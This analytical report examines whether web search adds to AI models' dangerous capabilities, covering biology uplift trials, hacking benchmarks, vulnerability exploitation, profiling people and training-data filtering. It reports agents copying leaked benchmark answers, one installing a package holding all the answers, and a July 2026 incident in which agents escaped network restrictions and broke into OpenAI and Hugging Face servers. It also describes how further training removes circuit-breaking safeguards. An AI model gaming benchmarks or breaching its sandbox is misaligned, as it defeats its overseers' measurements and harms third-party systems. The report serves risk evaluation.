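SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* is the closest thing to a recent comparison. In June 2026, SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship model, with and without Codex, OpenAI's software for running a model as an agent. On World-Class Bio, the test of rare specialist knowledge, the model scored 68% with Codex and about 68% without it. Without Codex, it scored about 54% on virology troubleshooting and 60% on molecular biology. OpenAI gives almost the same figures, 53.5% and 60.0%, for the best configurations SecureBio reported, so Codex seems to have added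 nothing on any of the three tests.

It is unclear whether Codex could search the web in these runs. If it could, the result is striking evidence against a large gain from search, because obscure publications should help most with questions that only a handful of people can answer. If it couldn't, the result only shows that agent software doesn't help a model answer questions it can already answer in a single response.

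#### Search bundled with other tools

In the harder tests, models get search along with other tools and data, so nobody can tell how much search contributed. In one OpenAI test, a model predicts how well altered versions of a viral shell will assemble, using thousands of measured examples, a computer on which to run code, and web search. GPT-5.6 Sol's predictions had a correlation of 0.529 with the real results, compared with 0.288 for a simple baseline. Most of that improvement could have come from writing a good statistical program, without any help from the web.

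In April 2026, SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 on ABLE, a series of nine protein design tasks, and gave it web search, tools for running code, and specialised biological AI models. SecureBio praised how well the model combined its knowledge with these tools, but here too the scores can't show which of them mattered. The model also refused most of the tasks, at least in part. In many runs of one task, it refused and then searched the web for a supposedly safer alternative that met many of the original task's criteria.

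Occasionally, a test that gives models search together with other tools produces scores so low that search can't have contributed much. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports one such test, in which models with a computer and a browser predicted which designed proteins would bind to their targets. A model with extra biology training scored 3.13%, and the ordinary GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%. The experimental results were unpublished, so the models couldn't look them up.

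#### Other influences on the scores

Refusals now affect the published scores far more than browsing did in 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the model, which OpenAI released in September 2026, a score of 63.3% on the tacit knowledge test, or 90.0% if every refusal counts as a correct answer. The same adjustment raises its TroubleshootingBench score from 48.4% to 63.5%. The higher figures are upper limits, since the model would have got some of the refused questions wrong. Even so, the gap of nearly 27 points on the tacit knowledge test makes it risky to compare a hosted model that refuses with an open-weight model trained not to refuse.

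Extra training in biology can also help more than a browser. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is a version of GPT-5.5 that OpenAI trained further for life-science research and offers only to approved organisations. It scored 53.3% on TroubleshootingBench, against 44.1% for GPT-5.5, but slightly lower on ProtocolQA, at 36.4% against 37.3%. OpenAI had also trained it not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, which may account for some of the 9-point gain. GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses roughly ten times as much computing per answer, scored 49.6% on TroubleshootingBench without the specialist training. Gains like these come from the model's weights or from extra computing, so someone hosting a good enough model themselves could get either offline.

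Small differences between scores in different reports mean very little. OpenAI's June figure for GPT-5.5 on TroubleshootingBench was 44.1%, but in July OpenAI described GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 48.0% as lower than GPT-5.5's. On World-Class Bio, SecureBio scored a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 at 53.2%, while the July card has 59.7%. The versions and settings presumably differed. Comparing a score with search from one report to a score without it from another could therefore show a gain or loss of several points that had nothing to do with search.

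#### Do gains shrink as models improve?

On short questions, improvements in the models themselves probably raise scores more than search does, because a model that knows more has less to look up. Deep research scored 27% on ProtocolQA without a browser in early 2025, and by July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol scored 43.5%. Even if Sol had a browser, that rise of more than 16 points is far larger than the single point that browsing added for deep research.

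Part of the shrinkage may come from the tests themselves. OpenAI thinks the tacit knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench may be close to saturation, the point at which a test can no longer distinguish between strong models, and is considering retiring both. Some of the remaining errors may come from ambiguous questions or faulty answer keys, which search cannot correct. A retrieval gain of zero on such a test would therefore be weak evidence of how much search helps with real work.

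The gain from search could just as well be growing on longer projects. Better models choose better searches and make better use of what they find, and a project that depends on a dozen papers gives them more chances to benefit than a multiple-choice question does. SecureBio's impressions of ChatGPT agent suggested this, but they came from eight people trying out one product. SecureBio could look for firmer evidence with ABLE, where web search is already a separate tool, by removing search, leaving the code and the biological models in place, and rerunning the same tasks.

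## Trials in which people already had the internet

In trials with an internet-only baseline, everyone has web access, so the difference between the groups is what a model adds for people who can already look things up. Tests that switch a model's search tool on and off leave out the user, who has a browser either way.

The footnote in *Deep Ignorance* predicts that people with a search engine lose little by doing without a model. A small difference between people with and without a model would support that prediction, and a large one would count against it. But a large difference wouldn't show how much of the help came from the model's own search tool, because it would include the effects of everything else the model can do.

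### Novices with and without models

Zhang and colleagues published their study of computer-based biology tasks in February 2026. Ten of their 57 novices had backgrounds outside science and technology, in subjects such as English, film and psychology. These ten answered the question-based tests, alternating between using models and not using them. The other 47 could program, and most did one longer task, either with models or without them.

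When given models, participants could use o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and several others. They could also make up to one request an hour to Gemini Deep Research, a Google product that searches the web and writes a report.

| Task | Web only | Web and models |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.051 | 0.277 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.104 | 0.413 |
| ABC-Bench, one of three programming tasks | 0.167 | 0.778 |
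| Long-Form Virology | 0.582 | 0.534 |

Across all eight task sets, the odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high with models as without them (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Adjusted accuracy was about 5% without models and just over 17% with them, roughly three and a half times as high. The paper mistakenly describes the odds ratio as a 4.16-fold increase in accuracy.

That is still a large gain. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting experiments, novices with models outscored experts who could search the web but not use models (0.277 against 0.222). The comparison somewhat favors the novices, who had up to an hour and a half for each question, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes. On a test of standard molecular biology methods, the experts scored higher (0.325 against 0.253).

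These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a person can simply use the search tool themselves. The web-only participants did use it, and they got about one question in 20 right on the virology test. One wrote that the biggest obstacle was sources that were far too complex to understand. Another described having to sift through papers with no background knowledge. Participants could find documents but often couldn't use them, which weakens the footnote's argument when the model is capable.

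Most of the gain probably didn't depend on a model searching the web. Gemini Deep Research is the only model the researchers describe as having internet access, and one participant complained that the models lacked it. Participants used Deep Research in 37.5% of the tasks they did with models. If the other models added nothing, Deep Research would have had to raise accuracy on those tasks by about 32 points to account for the whole gain of about 12 points. That seems unlikely, because models answering on their own often outscored the novices.

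If the other models were offline, most of the work in the group with models resembled what someone could do by running a self-hosted model without a search tool in one window and a browser in another. But this is an inference. The researchers don't report separate scores for tasks done with and without Deep Research. Such scores would be hard to interpret anyway, because people chose when to use it and may have saved it for the hardest questions.

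### When everyone had the key paper

Models helped on seven of the eight task sets. On the eighth, Long-Form Virology, a design task that took up to 13 hours, the group without models scored slightly higher. The researchers had given every participant the published paper describing the method behind the task and two hours to study it before they started the task's six linked parts.

This test is close to a natural experiment on the value of finding literature. In the other tests, novices had to work out what to read as well as understand it. Here they only had to understand it, and the advantage from having models disappeared. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the paper changed the task from finding literature to interpreting it. A participant without models similarly said that a model wasn't as necessary for this task because there was no information to track down and summarise.

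This interpretation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Only 15 people did the task, so each group had seven or eight members. A difference of 0.048 between groups that small is not meaningful. The ABC-Bench tasks also had 15 participants each, so a gap as wide as the one in the table would have been visible in Long-Form Virology too, but a moderate benefit from models could easily have gone unnoticed.

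The format of Long-Form Virology and the kind of people who did it are unlikely to be the whole reason that models stopped helping. The ABC-Bench tasks also required programming and were done by people from the same technical group, and models helped on two of the three. On the third, both arms scored zero.

A more serious problem is that the researchers gave the paper to the participants but not to the models. A participant might therefore have had the exact source while a model advised them from a vaguer memory of it, or from some other paper. Anyone who trusted the model over the source could have done worse as a result. The scores of the group with models did decline slightly during the task, while on most other tests they rose with time. A model that had also read the paper might have helped much more.

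Refusals may also have played a part. When the researchers ran four models on the task without a human, two refused most or all of the prompts. Participants could switch to a different model, but they may have lost time doing so.

The researchers also left out part of an instruction in the version they gave people. This affected three of the ten marking criteria for the final part, and they marked people only on the other seven. Both human groups had the same incomplete instruction, so the omission probably doesn't explain why their scores were so close, but it does spoil the comparison between people and models working alone.

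No group did the task without the paper. If models had helped such a group a great deal, the explanation would look right. If they hadn't, these models were probably just not much use for the task.

If the explanation is right, it would support the footnote in *Deep Ignorance* in one respect, because people who already had the right document gained little from a model. It would also suggest that much of the help models give novices is in finding that document. But finding a paper doesn't always require live search. This one was a standard reference on its method, and a model can often name a standard reference from memory, after which anyone can look it up. The models that worked alone had web access and consistently found suitable literature, but the researchers report no runs without web access.

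### What the models helped with

After each task, the researchers asked participants with models which form of help had been most useful. The most common answer was explanations of concepts, with 35% of responses, followed by information retrieval with 25%. Error detection received 12%.

The researchers got a different ranking when they analysed what participants wrote about their work. They had a language model label the responses, with the condition hidden, and estimated how often various behaviours occurred. Access to models added 37 percentage points to the share of responses that mentioned correcting a major error and 16 points to the share that listed sources or materials. It made no significant difference to how often people did their own research. The researchers concluded that error correction may explain the gains better than information gathering does.

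If they are right, a search tool matters less than the participants thought, because noticing a serious mistake in a plan depends mainly on knowledge and reasoning, both of which are contained in the model's weights.

It would be a mistake to lean on this too heavily, however. The 95% interval for the 37-point increase runs from about 6 to 67 points. The estimate is also difficult to square with the study's simple counts, in which only 17% of those with models, and 10% of those without, mentioned a major correction even once. (The researchers don't intend these counts for comparing the groups, but a 37-point rise still looks too large beside them.)

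The measure of research is also flawed because it excluded anything that people did through a language model, so it would not count questions that a novice put to o3 instead of Google. Of the participants with models, 93.5% used them for research at some point. The finding that people did about as much research of their own as before is therefore weak evidence of whether the models gave them useful information. The analysis also does not show that the people who corrected more errors scored higher.

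### Eight weeks in a laboratory

All of these tasks took place at a computer. By early 2025, o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that it was unclear whether a novice could use that help to do laboratory work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices had access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Participants received safety training and a short course on using language models, but no instructions for the experiments. They had to work out the methods themselves and choose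 their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

The five tasks represented stages in producing a virus and used only harmless materials. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%).

With so few successes, the result can't rule out a sizeable benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Given the rate they saw in the internet-only group, they estimate the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

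The intermediate results were more favourable to models. The group with models had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Those with models also finished about six days sooner on average. When the researchers pooled the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So models probably gave a modest benefit, and a very large one is unlikely.

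#### Could the models search?

The methods section doesn't say whether the models' own web search was on. It lists the model families and says that the models ran without safety classifiers and that participants could use any model from the three companies and switch between them. Products from these companies offered search by then, so some participants probably used it, but that is a guess.

Whether the models could search the web matters less than it might, since everyone in the group with models could also use Google, YouTube, scientific databases and online textbooks themselves. That group ran fewer searches than the internet-only group, so the models seem to have replaced some ordinary searching.

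Both groups named YouTube most often as a helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that people may learn sterile technique, or how healthy cells look, better from a demonstration than from text. Hosted search offers no obvious advantage here, because anyone with a browser can watch the same videos. The finding also lends some support to sceptics who think that hands-on skill is the main obstacle, although more than half of the internet-only group learned to keep cells alive without a teacher, well above what the researchers had expected.

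Models did worst at DNA assembly, where they often produced incorrect sequences or recommended the wrong materials. People with models submitted their first request for materials sooner than people without them, but were no quicker to request the right ones. A better search tool might have prevented some of these mistakes, since models are bad at reproducing exact information like sequences and product details from memory. But the participants had access to the same databases and didn't catch the errors, perhaps because they didn't know that anything needed checking.

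Heavier use of models didn't predict success in cell culture either. Over the eight weeks, participants with models lost some faith in them, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped.

This trial and the one by Zhang and colleagues both used models from mid-2025 and gave the comparison group the web, but written answers improved a lot while laboratory results improved slightly, if at all. The participants and tasks were different, so the results aren't directly comparable. Still, a search tool that improves written answers by a few more points would probably have even less effect on laboratory results.

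### The trials of 2024

Earlier trials found smaller effects on written plans and answers. Their age makes them weak evidence about current models, but comparing their designs is still useful because one tested a model with no search tool and another tested a model with a very good one.

The first was OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (January 2024), which divided 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students between an internet-only group and a group that also had GPT-4. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. The experts had a version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse, while the students had the standard one and spent some of their time trying to get past its safeguards, so the difference between the two gains doesn't isolate the effect of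 expertise.

For security reasons, GPT-4 had no browser or other tools in this trial. OpenAI acknowledged that tools could have made it considerably more useful. Participants with GPT-4 visited fewer web pages per question, so the model replaced some of their searching. The researchers were surprised by how much dangerous information people could find without AI, which would have left less for the model to add.

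RAND found no statistically significant difference in the quality of plans between participants who had language models and those who had only the internet. The participants had varied levels of expertise. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of the early evidence, reports that every study until then with an internet-only comparison had reached the same result.

Meta's trial of Llama 3, an open-weight model, comes closest to the situation of a self-hosted user. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), teams of two spent six hours planning a fictitious biological or chemical attack. Some teams had only the internet, while the others also had Llama 3 with web search, PDF reading, and code execution. Meta had also loaded hundreds of relevant scientific papers, selected by keyword, into the system.

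Llama 3 made no significant difference to the teams' performance. This was true for both model sizes that Meta tested, and for the chemical and biological scenarios separately. So in mid-2024, downloadable weights with live search and a ready-made library gave no measurable benefit over a browser. The most likely explanation is that the model was too weak to make good use of what it retrieved. A year later, Zhang and colleagues found a large benefit with much stronger models, most of which probably had no search tool. The two trials suggest that model quality matters more than search access, but the evidence is weak because the tasks were so different.

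### The same model with and without search

Each of these trials measures the combined effect of a model and whatever tools came with it, because none gave one group a model with search and another group the same model without it. OpenAI's participants all had a model that couldn't search, Meta's all had one that could, and Zhang and colleagues let people decide when to use Deep Research.

The missing trial would be simple to design. Everyone would have a browser and the same model, and the researchers would randomly decide whose model could search the web. Adding a third group that had to set up the model's search themselves would also let the researchers measure how far such setups fall short of the built-in search.

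A trial to measure the effect of search would be difficult because it would need to be large. Suppose search raised novices' accuracy from 17%, the level Zhang and colleagues found with models, to 22%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a trial would need nearly 1,000 independent answers in each group, and more in practice, because answers from the same person tend to resemble each other. Having each participant work both with and without search would reduce the number. For laboratory work, where only nine of 153 people completed the core tasks, a trial large enough to detect a small effect of search would probably be impractical.

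Researchers could get a rougher answer for much less money by adding a condition to a trial they already plan to run. Meta, for example, could have given some of its teams Llama 3 without the search tool or the library.

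## Cyberattack and targeting tasks that depend on recent facts

Computer security and fraud depend more than biology does on facts that change. Companies release software and fix flaws in it every week, and people move and change jobs. If search gives hosted products a large advantage on any tasks, it should be on tasks like these.

### Hacking puzzles with the browser on and off

OpenAI tested deep research, with its browser on and off, on more than 100 public hacking challenges in which the goal is to find a secret string called the flag. OpenAI first checked that every challenge could be solved offline and downloaded any software packages the model would need.

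| Level | No browser, 12 attempts | Browser, 12 attempts | Browser, one attempt | Browser, one attempt, leaked answers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 82% | 92% | 62.9% | 59.1% |
| Collegiate | 55% | 91% | 56.8% | 39% |
| Professional | 47% | 70% | 29.6% | 17.7% |

OpenAI concluded that most of the improvement from browsing came from contamination. When a challenge counted as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded, browsing added 36 points to the success rate at the collegiate level and 23 at the professional level. But in many attempts, the model had found crucial steps, or the flag itself, in a published write-up of the same challenge. When OpenAI removed those attempts, the single-attempt success rates fell to within the margin of error of the rates without a browser.

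Allowing 12 attempts makes the problem worse, because only one has to find a published solution. If each had an independent 10% chance of finding it, at least one of the 12 would succeed about 72% of the time.

Removing the attempts afterwards is a crude correction. Some of them might have succeeded without the leaked answer, so 17.7% may be too low. Removing them also changes the mix of challenges, because those with easily found solutions lose the most attempts.

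Wallace and colleagues blocked pages with solutions when they tested their specially trained gpt-oss, and they saw no cheating. According to a model that classified the attempts, gpt-oss did not try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something useful in 4%. If both figures are shares of all attempts, browsing helped about 15% of the time when gpt-oss tried it. Most failures had causes that search can't fix, such as misjudging time limits, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches too soon.

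Search made no visible difference in a longer exercise either. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini (2025) describes an attack on a simulated network modelled on a small online shop. Neither model could complete the attack unaided or with hints, whether or not it could browse, but both often succeeded once OpenAI supplied part of the solution as code. OpenAI had built the exercise from known kinds of attack. The hard part was finding the weaknesses and working out the order in which to use them, which the model could not have looked up online.

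### What counts as contamination

Copying a flag from a web page is clearly contamination. Other cases are harder to judge, because a model may come across a partial solution or a challenge's source code without looking for it. It may also look for a solution and find only a write-up of a different challenge, which OpenAI does not count as contamination. Human contestants search the web too, usually for background on the type of weakness they suspect.

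To see how often leaks happen, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026), in *CTFusion*, added web search to an existing agent and ran it on 180 puzzles from past contests, using three models that are now old. The agent's success rate rose from 12.59% to 24.07%, which is 62 more solutions across the three models. The logs contained 71 cases of cheating, so leaked answers could account for the whole gain, although some cases may have been repeated tries at the same puzzle. In one run, the agent installed a software package that contained the answers to the entire benchmark.

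In 63 of the 71 cases the agent copied the flag, which would be useless outside a contest, and in the other eight it used a published solution. Real attackers can also find published explanations of attacks on known flaws, so discarding every attempt that involved a published solution would exclude some genuine help from search, though only a little in this study.

Contamination can also come from training. The same three models, using two different agents, solved 14.4% of the old puzzles but 6.3% of new ones in live contests. The contests had similar difficulty ratings, but those ratings are rough, and Lee and colleagues could not separate the effect of memory from that of difficulty. When they told two of the models not to use anything remembered about a puzzle, the success rate fell from 13.6% to 9.7%. This suggests the models had memorised some answers, though the instruction may also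 have led them to use less ordinary knowledge.

Newer models seem to depend less on leaked answers, at least when they lack a search tool. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,056 flags that six recent models had obtained using the agent software to which Lee and colleagues had added search. The models got 72.9% of the flags by carrying out an attack and another 10.9% by reasoning. Of the remaining 16.2%, 151 flags were exposed in the test environment and only 17 came from memory or an outside source. The figure of 17 probably understates the role of memory, because a model that remembered a published solution and then carried it out would count as having attacked the system.

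In its system cards for o3 and ChatGPT agent, OpenAI published only offline scores for these puzzles. Blocking websites is less reliable than switching the browser off. For example, OpenAI first reported that o3 with browsing scored 43% on the biology test ProtocolQA, then reported a lower score after further work to remove contamination.

Restricting a model's network access can fail too. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI agents with reduced safeguards got around network restrictions while looking for benchmark solutions. They broke into OpenAI's research systems and into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent that does this can clearly hack, but its benchmark score no longer measures that ability well.

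### Flaws that became public after training

When someone discovers a flaw in software, the developer usually releases a patch, and a short description of the flaw appears in a public database. Attackers can still use the flaw against anyone who has not installed the patch. A model whose training ended before the flaw became public seems to need web search to help with such an attack.

The best-known early evidence is *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, in which Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) gave a GPT-4 agent five attempts at each of 15 real security flaws. The agent exploited 13 (87%) when given the public description of each flaw, and one (7%) without it. Eleven of the flaws had become public after GPT-4's training ended, and the agent exploited nine of those (82%) with descriptions. A short description therefore made up for most of what GPT-4 could not have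 known from its training.

The agent's tools included web search. Fang and colleagues mention removing only the description for the second test, so the agent could apparently still search but failed to find a substitute. It identified the right flaw in a third of cases and usually couldn't exploit it. Eight open models scored zero even with the descriptions, because they lacked the skill. Both results are from early 2024, and current models are far better at searching and hacking.

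A year later, descriptions of the flaws made less difference in *CVE-Bench* (2025), which tested three agents on web applications. Success rates reached 13% without descriptions and 25% with them. When given five attempts, one agent did better without a description because it could find easier flaws than the ones described.

By November 2026, the benefit of a description had become hard to detect, at least for agents that already had the patch. *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) turned web search off and gave agents compiled copies of a program's old and repaired versions, but no source code. Across 100 real flaws, GPT-5.6 found an input that triggered the flaw in 88 cases and produced a working attack in 20. The corresponding counts were 85 and 6 for Claude Opus 5, and 64 and 0 for Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot.

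On a subset of 50 tasks, GPT-5.6 produced working attacks on 24% of tasks without a description and 20% with one. Kimi K3 produced one more working attack with a description than without. Differences of one or two tasks are probably noise.

The patch itself seemed more useful. GPT-5.6 triggered the flaw in 55% of 20 tasks when it had only the old version, and in 90% when it also had the repaired one. Its rate of working attacks rose from 10% to 25%, a difference of only three tasks. In *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), an agent that started from the security patches reproduced more than half of 100 real flaws in an operating system kernel.

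More reasoning, which doesn't require a search tool, helped even more than the patch did. When Wijayadi and colleagues raised GPT-5.6 from no reasoning to the maximum on the same 20 tasks, the number of flaws it triggered rose from six to 18, and the number of working attacks it produced rose from zero to five.

A task involving a new software flaw requires information from outside the model, but often only a single document or software update, and both are normally public. A person can get either one by hand in a few minutes, so hosted search offers little advantage unless someone wants to cover many flaws at once.

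### Flaws with no public description

In October 2026, Heldt and colleagues tested agents on five pieces of software whose flaws had no public advisory or patch. The researchers had investigated four of the cases themselves, and they built the fifth, a variant of a protocol, for the test. They scored attacks from 0 to 1, with partial credit.

Claude Opus 5 had the highest average score, 0.600. Three models from Chinese developers, GLM-5.3, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K3, scored between 0.519 and 0.593, and the study's open-weight models are among them. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.133. Open-weight models therefore came close to the best hosted model, and scored well above another hosted model, on attacks with no published answer to look up. The sample is small, with nine or ten comparisons for each system, and the researchers chose software they knew well.

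They also gave GPT-6 Sol hints about where in the code to look, the kind of detail an advisory might contain. In seven matched pairs of attacks, the hints raised the score once, lowered it twice and made no difference four times. Seven pairs are too few to show that hints don't help, but there is no sign of the very large effect that descriptions had on GPT-4.

GPT-5.5 succeeded in 201 attacks on 209 publicly known flaws. Scores on unpublished flaws were much lower, but Heldt and colleagues warn against treating the gap as the value of public information, because the tasks also differed in difficulty, scoring and the systems tested. The agents also had crash reports for the known flaws.

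### Facts about people and organisations

Fraud and phishing, in which an attacker poses as someone the victim trusts, depend on facts about particular people. Scores on PersonQA, an OpenAI test of publicly available facts about people, and on the more general SimpleQA show how much search can add. The offline scores are from the o3 and o4-mini card of April 2025, and the scores with browsing are from the ChatGPT agent card of July 2025.

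| Test | Result | o3 without browsing | o3 with browsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | Correct | 59% | 96.6% |
| PersonQA | Incorrect | 33% | 2.4% |
| SimpleQA | Correct | 49% | 95.4% |
| SimpleQA | Incorrect | 51% | 4.6% |

Browsing added about 38 points on PersonQA and 46 on SimpleQA. These gains are much larger than any OpenAI reported in biology, where browsing added 7 points to o3's score on the tacit knowledge test and nothing to o4-mini's. The model or its settings may have changed slightly between April and July, but OpenAI attributes the higher scores to browsing. Some of the SimpleQA gain could come from pages that contain the test's answers.

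The drop in wrong answers may matter as much as the rise in correct ones, because a message that names the wrong employer or colleague can alert its victim. Without web search, o3 was wrong about people a third of the time.

Facts about people also go out of date. When OpenAI tested deep research on PersonQA, the model sometimes lost marks because its answers were more current than the answer key. For example, it correctly listed more children of a well-known person. Information about groups can change as quickly. One outside tester used deep research to identify the social media and communication channels of a group with a history of promoting violence.

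PersonQA probably understates how much search matters for targeting, since its questions only cover people whose details are already on record. A model is unlikely to have learned anything reliable about an ordinary employee at a small company. OpenAI was concerned that deep research could combine addresses, phone numbers, interests and family relationships from many sites into a profile far more revealing than any single page. It trained the model to refuse such requests. On 55 hand-written tests of its personal data policy, the released model complied with the policy 96% of the time, compared with 69% for a version OpenAI calls "rails free". Customers of the hosted product therefore have a good search tool, but the model usually won't use it for this purpose.

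None of these scores measures whether better facts make a fraud more likely to succeed. A convincing message may need only a name, an employer and a plausible reason for writing, which a person can find by hand. Automated search matters more when someone wants to research hundreds of people, because each target requires a new set of searches.

### Which of these tasks need search

A task needs search if it depends on a fact that is missing from both the model and the material it is given. Solving hacking puzzles and finding unpublished flaws rarely require search, because the agent finds the weakness by reading and testing the code. Work on recently published flaws depends on search only in part, since a person can supply the description or patch once and let the model do the rest offline. Researching people depends on it fully. A self-hosted user who wants to do that on a large scale needs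 a search tool, and the quality of that tool will limit what the model can find.

Real intrusions may depend more on outside facts than the hacking tests did. Those tests all gave the agent its target, whereas an attacker must first learn which organisations still run the vulnerable software. This information changes daily as people install updates, so it can't be in any model's weights. Some of it won't be in a general web index either, and for finding that part, hosted search would be no more useful than a self-hosted user's own search tool.

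## Whether search restores knowledge left out of training

Most of the models in the earlier tests already knew a good deal about the subjects tested, which is probably one reason search added so little to their biology scores. Some developers now filter hazardous documents out of the training data to keep that knowledge out of the released weights. Search matters more for these models because it may return what the developer removed. Much training text comes from the public web, so a search index may well contain the same documents.

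Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ordinary model scores 60 without search and 65 with it, while a filtered model scores 30 without search and 55 with it. The retrieval gain is 5 points for the ordinary model and 25 for the filtered one. Search narrows the gap between the models from 30 points to 10, so it restores two-thirds of what filtering removed.

### How *Deep Ignorance* filtered its data

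O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). They trained one on the full dataset and others on filtered versions of it.

The filter had two stages. First, a program searched each document for terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. If a document contained two or more of these terms, a small classifier then judged whether it was about the hazardous subject or only shared some of its vocabulary. The keyword search cleared more than 90% of documents, so running the classifier on the rest took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

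The researchers used the classifier in only one of their two main filtered versions, and only for the last 50 billion tokens. For the first 500 billion tokens, both versions left out every document the keyword search had flagged, which was 8.42% of documents. For the last 50 billion, the stricter version again left out every flagged document, or 9.36% of documents, while the milder version kept those the classifier approved and left out 4.96%.

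Filtering worked well on closed-book tests. Filtered models did no better than chance on hazardous biology when they had to rate each possible answer separately, and the researchers saw no loss on unrelated subjects.

However, there was little knowledge to remove. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once their models could score above 50% on WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice benchmark on which always picking the longest answer scores 46%. (They used harder subsets of the benchmark in their comparisons to limit such shortcuts.) OpenAI's deep research scored 87% on WMDP's biology questions without a browser. O'Brien and colleagues' study therefore shows that filtering can keep knowledge out of a weak model, which may be easier than keeping it out of a strong one.

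### Teaching the model what it missed

Anyone can train an open-weight model further, so the researchers tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject. They trained them on the documents the keyword list came from, for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout, whereas earlier safeguards, added after the main training, typically fail within a few hundred steps.

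O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 training steps is not very many, since someone able to run 100 could run a few thousand more at little extra cost. They think good training documents would be harder to obtain. WMDP's datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to create, and they are a fairly harmless stand-in for truly dangerous material.

A search tool avoids most of this difficulty. Retraining takes thousands of suitable documents, but answering a particular question with search may take only one, and the model doesn't have to retain it afterwards.

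### The open-book test

To test the effect of supplying text, the researchers took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers from the same collection and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. The questions were meant to be easy for experts to answer from memory, but easy for nonexperts only if they had the abstract. The models answered each question twice, once with the abstract and once without.

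The filtered models could still read about the facts that filtering had removed. When given the abstract, they performed well, as did the unfiltered model.

The researchers then added circuit breaking, which is extra training that disrupts a model's internal processing of text on a chosen subject while leaving its processing of other text mostly alone. Filtered models with circuit breaking resisted giving the correct answer even when the abstract contained it. Circuit breaking complements filtering, which limits what the model knows, by limiting what it can do with a document.

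Combining further training with the supplied abstract defeated every defence tested. The further training probably undid the circuit breaking, and the abstract then provided the missing fact. Even training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly disabled circuit breaking, so a company adapting such a model for harmless work could remove the safeguard by accident.

So circuit breaking might stop a self-hosted user who connects a search tool to the model without changing its weights. It would do much less against someone willing to modify the weights, which is the kind of user data filtering was meant to stop.

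### From reading an abstract to finishing a project

The open-book test measures reading, because the researchers chose the right abstract for every question. They did not test whether a filtered model could find that abstract among millions of others or combine it with several more. They note in a footnote that, even for isolated facts, a person with the same search tool could often do without the model.

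A model doing its own research has to choose search terms. The keyword filter removed documents containing the subject's vocabulary, so a filtered model might not know what to search for. It also might not notice that a paper is wrong. These problems may not be severe, because the first results often supply better terms for the next search. But even unfiltered agents often make poor use of what they find, as the *LiveBrowseComp* results showed.

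There seems to be no published experiment in which a filtered model runs its own searches on a long task. O'Brien and colleagues couldn't have run one with their models, which had no training as chatbots or agents. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still treats online retrieval as a limit on what training can guarantee. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) suggests that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from a few examples supplied by a search tool, but does not test the idea.

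If they are right, search would restore more knowledge for large models than for the small ones whose training data researchers have filtered so far. These are guesses, but a large model with good general knowledge of biology could probably fill in isolated facts from papers, while troubleshooting seems harder to restore because it depends on many small pieces of background knowledge that nobody would think to look up.

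The experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers would train two capable agents that differ only in how their training data was filtered, then give them long tasks on a harmless substitute subject. Each agent would do the tasks with and without the same search tool, as in the invented example above. Training a capable model twice would be the main expense.

### More thorough filters

Newer methods remove more than a document filter does. Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens, so a web page that mentions a dangerous technique in one sentence could stay in the training data without that sentence. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject. Their models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

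The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When whole documents were filtered instead, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Both methods became more effective as the models grew, though Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in much larger models.

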